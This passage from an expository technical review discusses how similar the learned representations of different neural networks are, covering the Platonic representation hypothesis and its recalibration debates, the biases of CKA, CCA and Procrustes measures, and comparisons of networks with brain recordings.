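This is the reverse of the usual pattern in image networks, where similarity falls with depth, and is what one would expect if a large shared vocabulary constrains the last features. But the theorem assumes that models have the same number of features and make the same predictions, and these four models differ in both, so the experiment isn't a strict test of it. The experiment also didn't vary how closely the models' predictions agreed, so it can't show that this agreement made the last layers similar.

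Kapoor and colleagues directly compared copies of Pythia-160M, a small language model, trained from different random seeds. They measured how well the copies' representations aligned on sentences from a standard test of whether two sentences mean the same thing. Alignment was high at every layer, and a rotation aligned the representations almost as well as an unrestricted linear map. Layers at similar depths matched best, both between seeds and between Pythia-160M and the smaller Pythia-70M.

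They also tracked alignment at the beginning, middle and end of the network across 154 training checkpoints. Alignment peaked after 8 to 10 billion tokens, about 3% of the way through training, then levelled off or fell slightly, even though the models' next-token predictions kept improving up to 300 billion tokens. Image networks also developed most of their similarity early, and better performance added little to it.

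If models became similar because their predictions approached the same ideal, alignment should keep rising as the predictions improve. The Pythia result is evidence against this being the main cause, but it does not contradict the theorem. Two models can both improve without their logits becoming more similar, because unlikely tokens have little effect on cross-entropy. The experiment also used representations of whole sentences, whereas the theorem concerns the features a model uses to predict each next token.

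### Why different tokenizers complicate the comparison

The GPT-2 models share one vocabulary, and the two Pythia models share another. But models from different developers often have different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. Logit 500 might belong to "cat" in one model and to a comma in another, so their logits can't be subtracted from each other.

Matching tokens by spelling doesn't fully solve the problem, because the same string can be a different class in each model. Suppose that after "She felt", 3% of texts continue with "unhappy" and 2% with other words that begin with "un". One model has separate tokens for "un" and "unhappy", while the other has only "un" and must build "unhappy" from pieces. The ideal probability of "un" is 2% in the first model and 5% in the second, although both describe the same texts.

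The identifiability theorem therefore doesn't apply to such a pair. The two models could assign the same probability to every complete text and still have no common set of next-token equations from which to derive a linear map. Researchers can compare how well the models predict by dividing each model's total loss on a passage by the passage's length in bytes, but this gives only one score per model and doesn't measure their features. To compare features, they can average each model's activations over all the tokens in a passage, which gives one vector per passage in each model. This method can also compare models that take different kinds of input.

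### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data, with different objectives and even on different kinds of input, are converging toward one statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In the hypothesis, images and texts are the shadows, and capable models recover the structure of the world that produced both.

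They first compared 78 image models on 1,000 photographs of places. Models that did well on more of 19 other image tasks were also more alike. However, many of the 78 had learned from synthetic images, and one was untrained. Some of the weaker models may therefore have differed because of unusual training data rather than low ability.

Their main evidence compares image models with language models. They took 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions, and gave the images to one model and the captions to the other. For each image, they found the ten other images with the most similar features. They did the same for the captions, then measured how far the two lists overlapped:

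$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\lvert N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)\rvert}{k}$$

Here $N_A(i)$ and $N_B(i)$ are the sets of the $k$ nearest neighbours of item $i$ in the two models, with $k = 10$ and $n = 1{,}024$. If the caption of a lighthouse photograph has the same ten neighbours as the photograph, that item scores 1.

The language models came from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours overlapped with those of the image models. The highest score was about 0.16, which means 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten. Unrelated features would share about 0.1 neighbours out of ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 reflects strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement between structures that mostly differ.

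Huh and colleagues compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and reported the highest score, so these scores aren't measurements of final layers. They also averaged each caption's features over all its tokens, and found no strong alignment when they used only the last token. A model uses the last token's features in the last hidden layer to predict what follows the caption. The similarity therefore seems to lie in how a model summarises a passage rather than in the features its output layer uses to continue it.

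An image model and a language model have no common list of classes, but related data can still explain their similarity. People photograph things they also write about, and captions usually name what is in the picture. Some of the image models also had a more direct connection with language. Several learned from ImageNet categories, which are named after nouns, and the CLIP models learned to match images with captions. The CLIP models were the most aligned with language models, and training them further to classify ImageNet pictures reduced this alignment. The clearest evidence therefore comes from models such as DINOv2 and MAE, which learned from images without labels or captions.

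### How different data could lead to one geometry

Huh and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect convergence. Consider a network that learns to tell whether two observations occurred close together or came from unrelated moments. Under certain conditions, its best possible features satisfy

$$f(x_a)\cdot f(x_b) = \log\frac{P(x_a,x_b)}{P(x_a)\,P(x_b)} + c$$

where $P(x_a,x_b)$ is the probability that the two observations occur together and $c$ is a constant. The logarithm is the pointwise mutual information, which is positive for things that occur together more often than chance. If rivers and bridges occur together four times as often as chance, it is $\log 4$, or about 1.39.

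Suppose that every event in the world produces exactly one image and one sentence, and that no two events produce the same image or the same sentence. The images of a river and a bridge then occur together exactly as often as the corresponding sentences do. An image network and a language network would learn the same dot products, apart from an additive constant. CKA removes this constant when it subtracts the means, so the CKA between two ideal networks would be 1.

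A real caption omits most of what its photograph shows, and many photographs fit the same caption. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that words may not convey the experience of a solar eclipse and that a picture can hardly express "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggest that the information an image and its caption share limits how similar the models can become. Consistent with this, longer and more detailed captions gave higher similarity scores.

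They also tested the mechanism on colours. They arranged pixel colours by how often they occurred near each other in CIFAR-10 photographs, and separately arranged 20 colour words by how language models represented them. Both arrangements resembled the way people perceive colours. This is good evidence that different data can lead to a common structure, but colour is a small domain in which language and images record much the same relations.

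A philosophical critique, *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), argues that the reported alignment may partly reflect spurious correlations, and that similarity alone doesn't show that a model represents reality. The scores are well above those of unrelated features, so chance alone can't explain them. But two networks trained on related human records of the world could share the patterns and omissions of those records as well as the structure of the world.

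### Recalibrating the scores against chance

Huh and colleagues first used CKA and found only a very weak trend. They preferred neighbour overlap because CKA also depends on exactly how similar unrelated things are, such as an orange and Bill Gates, which may not matter. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that chance also inflates the two measures by different amounts.

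Unrelated sets of features can have a high CKA if they are wide. For two sets of independent random features with $n$ inputs and $d$ units of equal variance, linear CKA is roughly $d/(n+d)$. In the image–text comparisons, $d/n$ ranged from 0.19 to 8, which would give random features a CKA between 0.16 and 0.89. Real features vary mainly along fewer directions, which lowers these values, but wider models still have a higher chance level. The chance level of neighbour overlap is $k/(n-1)$, regardless of width.

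Taking the highest score over all pairs of layers inflates the result further. Two models with 12 layers each give 144 chances of a high score, and two with 24 layers each give 576. Since larger models tend to be wider and deeper, their scores can rise with size even if their real similarity doesn't.

To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the right images, then repeated the whole comparison, including the search for the best pair of layers. After many shuffles, they took $\tau$, a level that at most 5% of chance scores would exceed, as the new zero:

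$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\!\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

For example, a raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2, while a perfect score stays at 1.

They applied this method to 204 pairs of image and language models and calculated how strongly each measure correlated with the language models' ability, before and after the correction. The correlation dropped from 0.89 to 0.39 for Procrustes distance and from 0.86 to 0.45 for linear CKA, but stayed near 0.85 for neighbour overlap. A comparison of video models with language models gave a similar result.

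Neighbour overlap depends only on which items are closest, not on how close they are. A version of CKA that responds mainly to short distances showed no alignment after calibration. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that models converge on which items are neighbours but not on the distances between them. They present this as refining the original hypothesis, not refuting it. The evidence against overall convergence is less clear-cut than their statement that the trend "disappears" suggests, since a correlation of 0.45 is weaker but not zero.

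In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that calibration can remove a real trend. The highest score among shuffled captions may come from a different pair of layers than the highest real score. If some layers of a larger model have features that vary in many directions, their high chance level raises the threshold for the whole model, including the layers with the real match. In the first LLaMA family, calibration changed the correlation between score and model size from 0.68 to −0.85, and Shi and colleagues could predict the drop from each model's features alone.

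When Shi and colleagues fixed the layers in advance, the trend in calibrated CKA kept its direction, both halfway through the models and at the last layer. This is a strong objection to treating the lost trend as evidence that overall geometry doesn't converge. It isn't an objection to using the correction for its original purpose, which is to test whether the best match between two models is better than chance. They conclude only that overall convergence remains an open question.

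### Broad categories and fine details

Even the neighbour overlap that survived recalibration may show less similarity between models than it seems to. With 1,024 images, the ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1% of a small and varied collection. For a picture of a car, two models might share a neighbour simply because it is the only other car in the collection. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) kept the same test images but searched for their neighbours among many more. In a larger collection, the nearest neighbour in an image model might be a car in the same pose, while in a language model it might be a caption about the same make of car.

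The overlap between the image model DINOv2 and a version of OpenLLaMA at $k=10$ was 0.135 with 1,024 candidates and 0.008 with 15 million. At $k=1$, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. The larger collection came from a different source, but overlap also fell as the researchers enlarged the Wikipedia set to a million. It stayed stable when they set $k$ to 1% of the collection's size.

Koepke and colleagues conclude that image and language models agree on broad categories but organise the details within them differently. They think the "local" agreement that Gröger and colleagues found is coarse, because 1% of a small collection covers a wide range of meanings. They also found that the original trend levelled off for more recent language models, and that overlap fell when they allowed several valid captions per image.

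Shi and colleagues reply that overlap falls at least partly because, with $k$ fixed, a larger collection moves the tenth neighbour closer to the test image, so the measure depends on finer distinctions. Models that agree on broad distinctions but disagree on fine ones will then score lower, even though neither has changed. Scores from small and large collections therefore aren't directly comparable, but fine agreement may still be weak. Overlap stayed stable as the collection grew for pairs of models that both process images or both process text, so searching more items doesn't automatically lower it.

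Another way to look for large-scale agreement is to compare minimum spanning trees, each of which joins all the items into a single network with the smallest possible total link length. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that image and language models share more of these links than chance would produce in all 204 pairs, and that the overlap varies with model size much as neighbour overlap does. Agreement weakened when the shared links also had to have similar lengths. But the tree always includes each item's link to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88% of those that two models shared. The tree therefore adds little evidence of large-scale agreement beyond what the nearest neighbours provide.

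*Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026) provides more direct evidence of coarse agreement by comparing images and texts at several scales. Across datasets, models and measures, alignment was much stronger between the centres of clusters than between the items inside a cluster. For most measures, the ten directions with the most variance contained most of the alignment. Mehrer and colleagues had found a similar contrast between class centres and individual images in networks trained on the same labels. The models in the 2026 paper had no labels in common, so related data can evidently produce coarse similarity without a shared output layer.

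## How class structure and the choice of measure raise similarity scores

Two classifiers trained on the same labels could group inputs by class in the same way but represent almost everything else differently. Their similarity score may be close to 1 or close to 0, depending on how much weight the measure gives to the directions in which the features vary most.

### Nine shared directions out of 509

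Suppose two image classifiers have ten classes each. In both networks, nine directions of the penultimate features separate the classes and hold half the variance. The networks agree perfectly along these nine directions. The other half of the variance lies in 500 further directions, which are uncorrelated between the networks. For example, one network's extra directions might vary with a photograph's background, and the other's might vary with the lighting.

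Linear CKA between these two networks is 0.98, while mean CCA is 0.02. Kornblith and colleagues give formulas that explain the difference. Let $\lambda_i$ be the variance of the first network's features along their $i$-th principal direction, and let $u_i$ be the list of the inputs' positions along that direction, scaled to length 1. Let $\lambda'_j$ and $u'_j$ be the same quantities for the second network. Then

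$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\,\lambda'_j\,(u_i\cdot u'_j)^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_j\lambda_j'^2}}$$

The mean squared canonical correlation uses the same overlaps without the weights:

$$\frac{1}{p}\sum_{i,j}(u_i\cdot u'_j)^2$$

Every canonical correlation in this example is either 0 or 1, so squaring makes no difference and the second formula also gives mean CCA.

If the total variance is 1, each class direction holds 0.5/9, or about 0.0556, and each of the other directions holds 0.5/500, or 0.001. Only the class directions overlap between the networks, so

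$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{9\times 0.0556^2}{9\times 0.0556^2 + 500\times 0.001^2} \approx \frac{0.0278}{0.0283} \approx 0.98, \qquad \text{mean CCA} = \frac{9}{509}\approx 0.02$$

A class direction has about 56 times as much variance as any other direction. CKA multiplies the variances of the two networks, so a class direction counts about 3,000 (56 × 56) times as much as any other direction.

The CKA score barely depends on the 500 other directions. Even if they matched perfectly, the score would rise by less than 0.02. The class directions can produce a high score with less than half the variance. If they held 30% of it, CKA would be 0.91, and if they held 12%, it would still be about 0.5.

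Mean CCA ignores how much variance each direction holds. It would be 0.02 whether the shared directions held 1% or 99% of the variance, and it doesn't show that those directions determine the predictions. Procrustes alignment falls between the two. Its squared distance is 1 on a scale from 0 to 2, because half the variance matches.

These figures are for an unlimited number of test images. With 10,000 images, the canonical correlations between two unrelated sets of 500 directions would average about 0.19 by chance. Mean CCA would then be near 0.2, but CKA would hardly change.

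In this example, within-class CKA would be 0, because directions that only separate the classes don't vary within a class. Within-class CKA was high in Kornblith and colleagues' networks, which suggests that real networks can share more than this pair does.

### Deleting most of a layer

Ding and colleagues tested how much of a layer's content can be removed before its similarity score changes detectably. They used BERT, a language model with 12 layers of 768 units. They deleted the last layer's principal components (its directions of variation), starting with the smallest, and compared what remained with the original features. They counted a change as detectable once it exceeded the distance between two BERT models trained from different random seeds.

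With CKA, they had to delete 97% of the components to reach that point. By then, a linear classifier predicting the sentiment of sentences from these features had dropped from 80% to 63% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. With Procrustes distance, they had to delete about 85% of the components, which left accuracy at 70%. With projection-weighted CCA, they had to delete about 55%, which left it at 75%.

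The eigenvalue weighting explains why CKA changes so late. Between a set of features and a version with some components deleted,

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{\text{kept}}\lambda_i^2}{\sum_{\text{all}}\lambda_i^2}}$$

In the example with 509 directions, deleting all 500 minor ones would remove half the variance and still leave a CKA of 0.99 with the original.

Under projection-weighted CCA, the seventh layers of two BERT models with different seeds were further apart than the seventh layer was from any other layer of its own network. CKA could distinguish the seventh layer of another network from the fourth or tenth layer of the same one, and Procrustes could distinguish layers that were four or five apart.

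Both tests rest on intuition about which differences matter, so Ding and colleagues also checked whether the measures track behaviour. They took the best-performing network or layer in a collection and measured how far the features of every other one were from it. The table gives the rank correlations between these distances and the differences in performance. They could not compute projection-weighted CCA for the image networks because the layers had more units than there were test images.

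| What varied | Performance measured | Procrustes | CKA | Projection-weighted CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer of BERT | Linear classifier for sentiment | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| Seed of BERT and number of deleted components | Linear classifier for sentiment | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| Seed of BERT's final training | Accuracy on misleading sentence pairs | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
| Seeds of both training stages, smaller BERT | Accuracy on sentences with antonyms | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
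| Seed and layer of ResNet-14 | Linear classifier for CIFAR-100 | 0.485 | 0.507 | – |
| Seed of ResNet-14 | Accuracy on distorted photographs | 0.060 | 0.041 | – |

Procrustes was the most consistent measure, but the last row is the most relevant to pairs of networks that differ only in their seeds. Among a hundred such ResNet-14 networks, the similarity of two networks' features barely predicted whether they performed equally well on distorted images.

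The results on the misleading sentence pairs also give reason to doubt that a good measure should ignore the seed. The BERT models had similar accuracy on ordinary sentences, but their accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. Distances computed only on ordinary sentences partly predicted those differences in accuracy, so some of the variation between seeds reflected real differences between the models.

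The best measure can also change with the architecture. In Kornblith and colleagues' convolutional networks, mean CCA almost never identified the corresponding layer. In their transformer translation models, it did so in 85% to 95% of cases, depending on where in each layer they took the activations, while linear CKA did so in 74% to 96%.

### Changing CKA without changing the predictions

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, showed that moving some of the examples in a direction the output layer doesn't use can change CKA drastically. Split the examples into two groups and move one group far away along a fixed direction. If $S$ is either group and contains a share $\rho$ of the examples, CKA between the original and the altered features approaches

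$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\lVert \text{mean of } S\rVert^2}{\text{mean of } \lVert x\rVert^2}\cdot\sqrt{D}, \qquad D = \frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

where the means refer to the original, centred features and $D$ is an estimate of how many dimensions they effectively occupy. Suppose that one image of average length out of 10,000 moves away and that $D$ is 9. The limit is then 3/9,999, or 0.0003, even though the other 9,999 images have kept their exact arrangement. If one whole class of a fully collapsed ten-class network moves away, CKA drops from 1 to 0.33.

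Davari and colleagues took features from the last hidden layer of a CIFAR-10 network and moved those for groups of images in directions that kept the classes separate. CKA between the original and moved features soon fell to about zero, but a single linear classifier could still sort both versions with over 90% accuracy.

They then retrained a network to copy its own earlier outputs while matching CKA values they had chosen between its layers. They could make the first and last layers highly similar, or make all the layers dissimilar, and accuracy fell only from 85.9% to 85.4%. They also made the grid of CKA values between layers resemble a Christmas tree and a carrot. In the network whose layers they had made similar, training had moved part of one class far from everything else, a method they had not specified.

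This proves that a network's predictions don't determine its CKA values, but not that ordinary training produces such distortions. Davari and colleagues acknowledge that many applications may never encounter them. But something similar does occur naturally. *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (2022) examines networks that are large for the size of their training set. In these networks, long runs of hidden layers have high CKA with one another. One principal component holds a large fraction of the variance in these layers, and the same few images dominate throughout the run.

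Networks that compute the same function can also have a low CKA. Yamins and Nayebi prove that copying units can bring it arbitrarily close to zero. In the cat and dog example, network A has two uncorrelated units. Suppose one version of A has 100 copies of unit 1 and another has 100 copies of unit 2, with the output weights of the copies divided by 100. Both versions give exactly the same logits as A, but the CKA between them is 0.02.

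*Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) describes a subtler case, with four ReLU units that respond to directions on a circle and have preferred directions 90 degrees apart. Turning all four preferred directions by the same angle doesn't change how well a linear readout can recover the input direction, provided the readout turns with them, but it does change the similarities between inputs. For test inputs at the four compass points, the dot product between neighbours is 0 at one setting and 0.5 after a turn of 45 degrees. CKA between the two settings on these four inputs is 0.82. It falls below 1 because no rotation of the features maps one setting onto the other.

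### Similarity that comes from the images

Giving two networks the same images can also raise their similarity score, because an early layer tends to keep similar images close together whatever its weights are. In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) made two nearly random networks by adding strong noise to the weights of a trained ResNet-18. On 20 CIFAR-10 images, CKA between the first layers of these networks was 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between the first layers of the trained network and a copy trained further on CIFAR-10.

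To correct for this, they add a third table of similarities between the raw images. For each network, they find the multiple of this table that best fits the network's own table of similarities, subtract it from that network's table, and compute CKA on what remains. This reversed the order of the scores, giving 0.43 for the random pair and 0.72 for the trained pair.

They next tested whether the correction helps distinguish trained networks from random ones. They compared 50 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with one trained on ImageNet and counted how many pairs scored clearly higher than pairs of random networks. In the fourth of eight blocks, all 50 pairs did so with corrected CKA, whereas none or 28% did with ordinary CKA, depending on how the researchers generated the random networks. From the fifth block on, no more than 4% did with either version. Cui and colleagues suggest that the deep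 layers really differ because the two datasets have different classes.

The correction is therefore useful mainly in early layers. It assumes that image similarity adds to whatever else the features contain, which is less plausible in deep layers. It also removes any image structure that both networks learned to preserve. Subtracting the similarities of the previous layer instead worked better in deep blocks, but it discards everything the network has computed up to that point.

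Davari and colleagues found a related problem in the first layers. A network trained on true labels had a high CKA with both a network trained on random labels and an untrained one, although their filters looked completely different and their features were not equally useful for linear classification. High similarity in early layers thus doesn't mean that the networks have learned equally good features.

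### One score for ten thousand images

A single score for a whole test set can hide images that the two networks represent very differently. *Pointwise Representational Similarity* (Kolling, Speicher and colleagues, 2023) gives each image its own score. Row $i$ of a network's similarity table holds the dot products between image $i$ and every other image, and the score for image $i$ is the cosine between the two networks' rows for it.

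They applied this to the penultimate features of ResNet-18 seed pairs trained on CIFAR-10, where CKA is above 0.9. Most of the 10,000 test images had high scores, but about 710 scored below 0.85. These were mostly images on which the two networks disagreed, so at least one network was wrong. When they distorted a tenth of the test images, those images scored lower than the rest.

Part of this result follows from class structure. In two fully collapsed networks with ten classes, an image would score 1 if the networks agreed on its class and about −0.11 if they disagreed, regardless of what else the image showed. A low score for an individual image can therefore reflect disagreement about its label without adding information about the features.

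Networks can also have similar features but make different predictions. Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, studied networks trained to resist small image changes designed to fool them. As this resistance increased in ImageNet networks, their penultimate features became more alike according to CKA, Procrustes and two other measures, but their predictions agreed less often.

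Klabunde and colleagues then compared the features separately for images on which two networks agreed and images on which they disagreed. CKA and the other two measures of overall structure were slightly higher for the images on which they disagreed. A measure based on each image's ten nearest neighbours was lower for those images, but by less than one neighbour. This doesn't directly contradict Kolling and colleagues, because they compared each image's position relative to all the other images, while Klabunde and colleagues measured only how the images in each group were arranged among themselves.

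The researchers traced the disagreement to the output layers. When they replaced these with newly trained ones, the networks agreed more often despite becoming less accurate, which usually lowers agreement. The researchers suggest that the original output layers hadn't had enough time to adjust to features that settled late in training. The rise in feature similarity was less general, and on ordinary images it did not appear consistently in networks trained on CIFAR-10 or on a 100-class version of ImageNet.

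### Easy features take up most of the variance

The minor directions discussed so far could have been noise, but Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, describe networks in which a low-variance feature matters as much as a high-variance one. They trained a small network to answer two yes-or-no questions about each input, an easy one that a linear rule could answer and a hard one that required a highly nonlinear rule. The network answered both perfectly on new inputs. In its penultimate-layer features, the easy answer accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for about 5%.

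If each answer occupied a single direction, the easy one would count 100 times as much in CKA. Two networks that represented the easy answer the same way could then score about 0.99, even if they represented the hard answer in unrelated ways.

Lampinen and colleagues found such misleading scores with representational similarity analysis (RSA), the method of comparing distance tables that Mehrer and colleagues used. Networks trained on both questions looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy one and very different from networks trained only on the hard one. Networks trained on several hard questions looked more like networks trained on several easy questions than like each other, even though the networks trained on easy questions couldn't answer the hard ones at all.

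They give two reasons for the imbalance. First, networks learn easy features earlier, and whatever they learn earlier tends to take up more variance. Training on the hard question first narrowed the gap. Second, a nonlinear rule can have several solutions that no linear map connects. For example, a network that detects whether exactly one of two inputs is on can draw its intermediate boundaries in different ways, so two networks may compute the same answer from features that look unrelated.

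The imbalance could be seen as a real property of the networks rather than a bias, and Lampinen and colleagues accept that it has real effects, for instance on how large a disturbance must be to change the output. They are concerned about researchers who treat the share of variance as a guide to importance.

### Controls and their costs

Each of these problems has a partial remedy:

| Control | Source of similarity it can reveal | Cost |
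|---|---|---|
| Compare untrained networks | Images and architecture | The baseline depends on how one generates the random weights |
| Train networks on shuffled labels | Fitting the same answers | Needs extra training, and memorising may use different features from ordinary learning |
| Subtract the label kernel | Separation of the classes | Also removes real knowledge about the classes |
| Compare images within each class | Separation of the classes | Leaves few images per score, which raises the chance level |
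| Use new and altered images | Memorised images, or agreement only on familiar inputs | A low score may only mean that the images confuse both networks |
| Use several measures | A few directions with high variance | The measures may conflict or have the same bias |

The result can depend entirely on the choice of random baseline. In the third block of Cui and colleagues' networks, ordinary CKA identified every trained pair when the random networks were made by shuffling the weights, but none when they were made by adding noise.

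Shuffled labels work best as a control when both networks are trained on the same shuffle. Any similarity in their features then can't come from learning the real classes. Morcos and colleagues' results with memorising networks show that shared labels alone don't guarantee a high score.

For late layers, the label kernel can take the place of the image table in Cui and colleagues' correction. If $c_A$ and $c_B$ are the two networks' CKA values with the label kernel, the similarity that remains is

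$$\frac{\mathrm{CKA}(A,B) - c_A c_B}{\sqrt{(1-c_A^2)(1-c_B^2)}}$$

This is the usual formula for a partial correlation, although Cui and colleagues add a step that removes negative eigenvalues from the corrected tables. In the example with nine shared directions, both networks have a CKA of 0.991 with the label kernel. The product of these values is 0.98, which exactly equals the CKA between the networks, so the remaining similarity is 0.

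The formula treats all classes as equally different. If both networks place cats near dogs, that agreement stays in the remaining score, although it concerns whole classes. Comparing images within each class removes it but requires enough images. ImageNet's validation set has only 50 per class, and with so few, two unrelated sets of 2,048 features with equal variance would have a CKA of about 0.98. A high within-class score therefore means little unless it is compared with the score for shuffled images.

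Results on new inputs also apply only to the inputs tested. Yamins and Nayebi point out that a CKA score establishes similarity only on the sampled inputs, unless these are varied enough to determine how the networks behave on the whole task.

Using several measures helps when they weight directions differently, as CKA and mean CCA do. It helps less with the bias toward easy features, because Lampinen and colleagues found similar distortions with measures that depend less directly on variance. Ignoring variance altogether would create another problem, since most dimensions of their small network had no effect on its answers. Umar and Laio prefer a measure based on the ranking of distances, partly because the common measures work poorly when features lie on strongly curved surfaces.

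### From similar last layers to the same features

Suppose a researcher reports a CKA of 0.95 between the penultimate features of two CIFAR-10 networks and concludes that they learned the same features. Whether that conclusion holds depends heavily on how close each network is to the label kernel. If both have a CKA of 0.97 with it, the formula above leaves a similarity of only 0.15, compared with 0.74 if both have a CKA of 0.90. The same score of 0.95 can therefore reflect little more than separated classes, or it can reflect a good deal of further agreement.

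The next step would be to compare the networks on new images within each class, and then on sketches or distorted photographs. If a pair still scored well above chance, the two networks would share something that the labels did not dictate. In the layer-by-layer studies, pairs of networks trained from different random seeds gave mixed results within classes, and their deep layers agreed less on altered images.

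Even a pair of networks that passed every test might differ in a low-variance feature. To find out whether both learned to recognise a feature like a bird's crest, a researcher has to look for it directly, such as by training a linear classifier for it on each network's features, or by altering the crest in the picture and checking whether both networks' predictions change. These methods can't reveal a feature that nobody thought to look for.

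### From brain-like layers to brain-like computation

Neuroscientists often record brain activity while people or animals look at pictures, then compare the recordings with each layer of a network. The layer with the highest similarity score does not necessarily compute what the recorded part of the brain computes.

The choice of pictures alone can produce a high score. If half of them show animals and half show tools, any brain area and any layer that separate the two groups will have similar tables, even if they have nothing else in common. This is the earlier example of the nine class directions, with one direction instead of nine. To test whether the grouping explains the score, researchers could compare pictures only within each group or repeat the comparison with an untrained network.

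The choice of measure can also affect which brain area seems to match best. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) compares CKA with RSA on the same recordings. CKA gave higher alignment than RSA in the lateral occipitotemporal cortex, a high-level visual area, and lower alignment in early visual areas. The two measures still correlated at 0.91 across all areas, so the overall map hardly changed.

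*Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) tests what a high score guarantees by optimising artificial data to resemble each of five sets of neural recordings and measuring how much task information a decoder can extract from the artificial data. The score at which the decoder recovered 90% of the task information in the recordings varied widely between measures and datasets. A CKA close to 1 did not guarantee that the artificial data encoded the task information in the same way as the recordings.

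Researchers often judge a model against a "noise ceiling", which is how accurately one person's brain activity predicts another's. Lampinen and colleagues warn that this ceiling may be too low. If two people compute the same thing in ways that no linear map connects, the mismatch looks like noise. A model could then reach the ceiling by matching only the easy features that everyone represents alike.

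Networks trained very differently, such as Mehta and Bonner's networks trained on only a few broad classes, can also predict brain activity well. The score therefore doesn't show which distinctions the brain area makes.

*Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) calls for stricter criteria, causal tests, and clear statements of which claims a given measure can support. It adds that larger vision models may predict neural responses better while working less like the brain. Causal tests, such as disturbing a feature and checking whether behaviour changes as predicted, are much stronger evidence than similarity. But Lampinen and colleagues point out that researchers usually use the same variance-based methods to choose which features to disturb, so a successful test can confirm one mechanism while others remain undiscovered.
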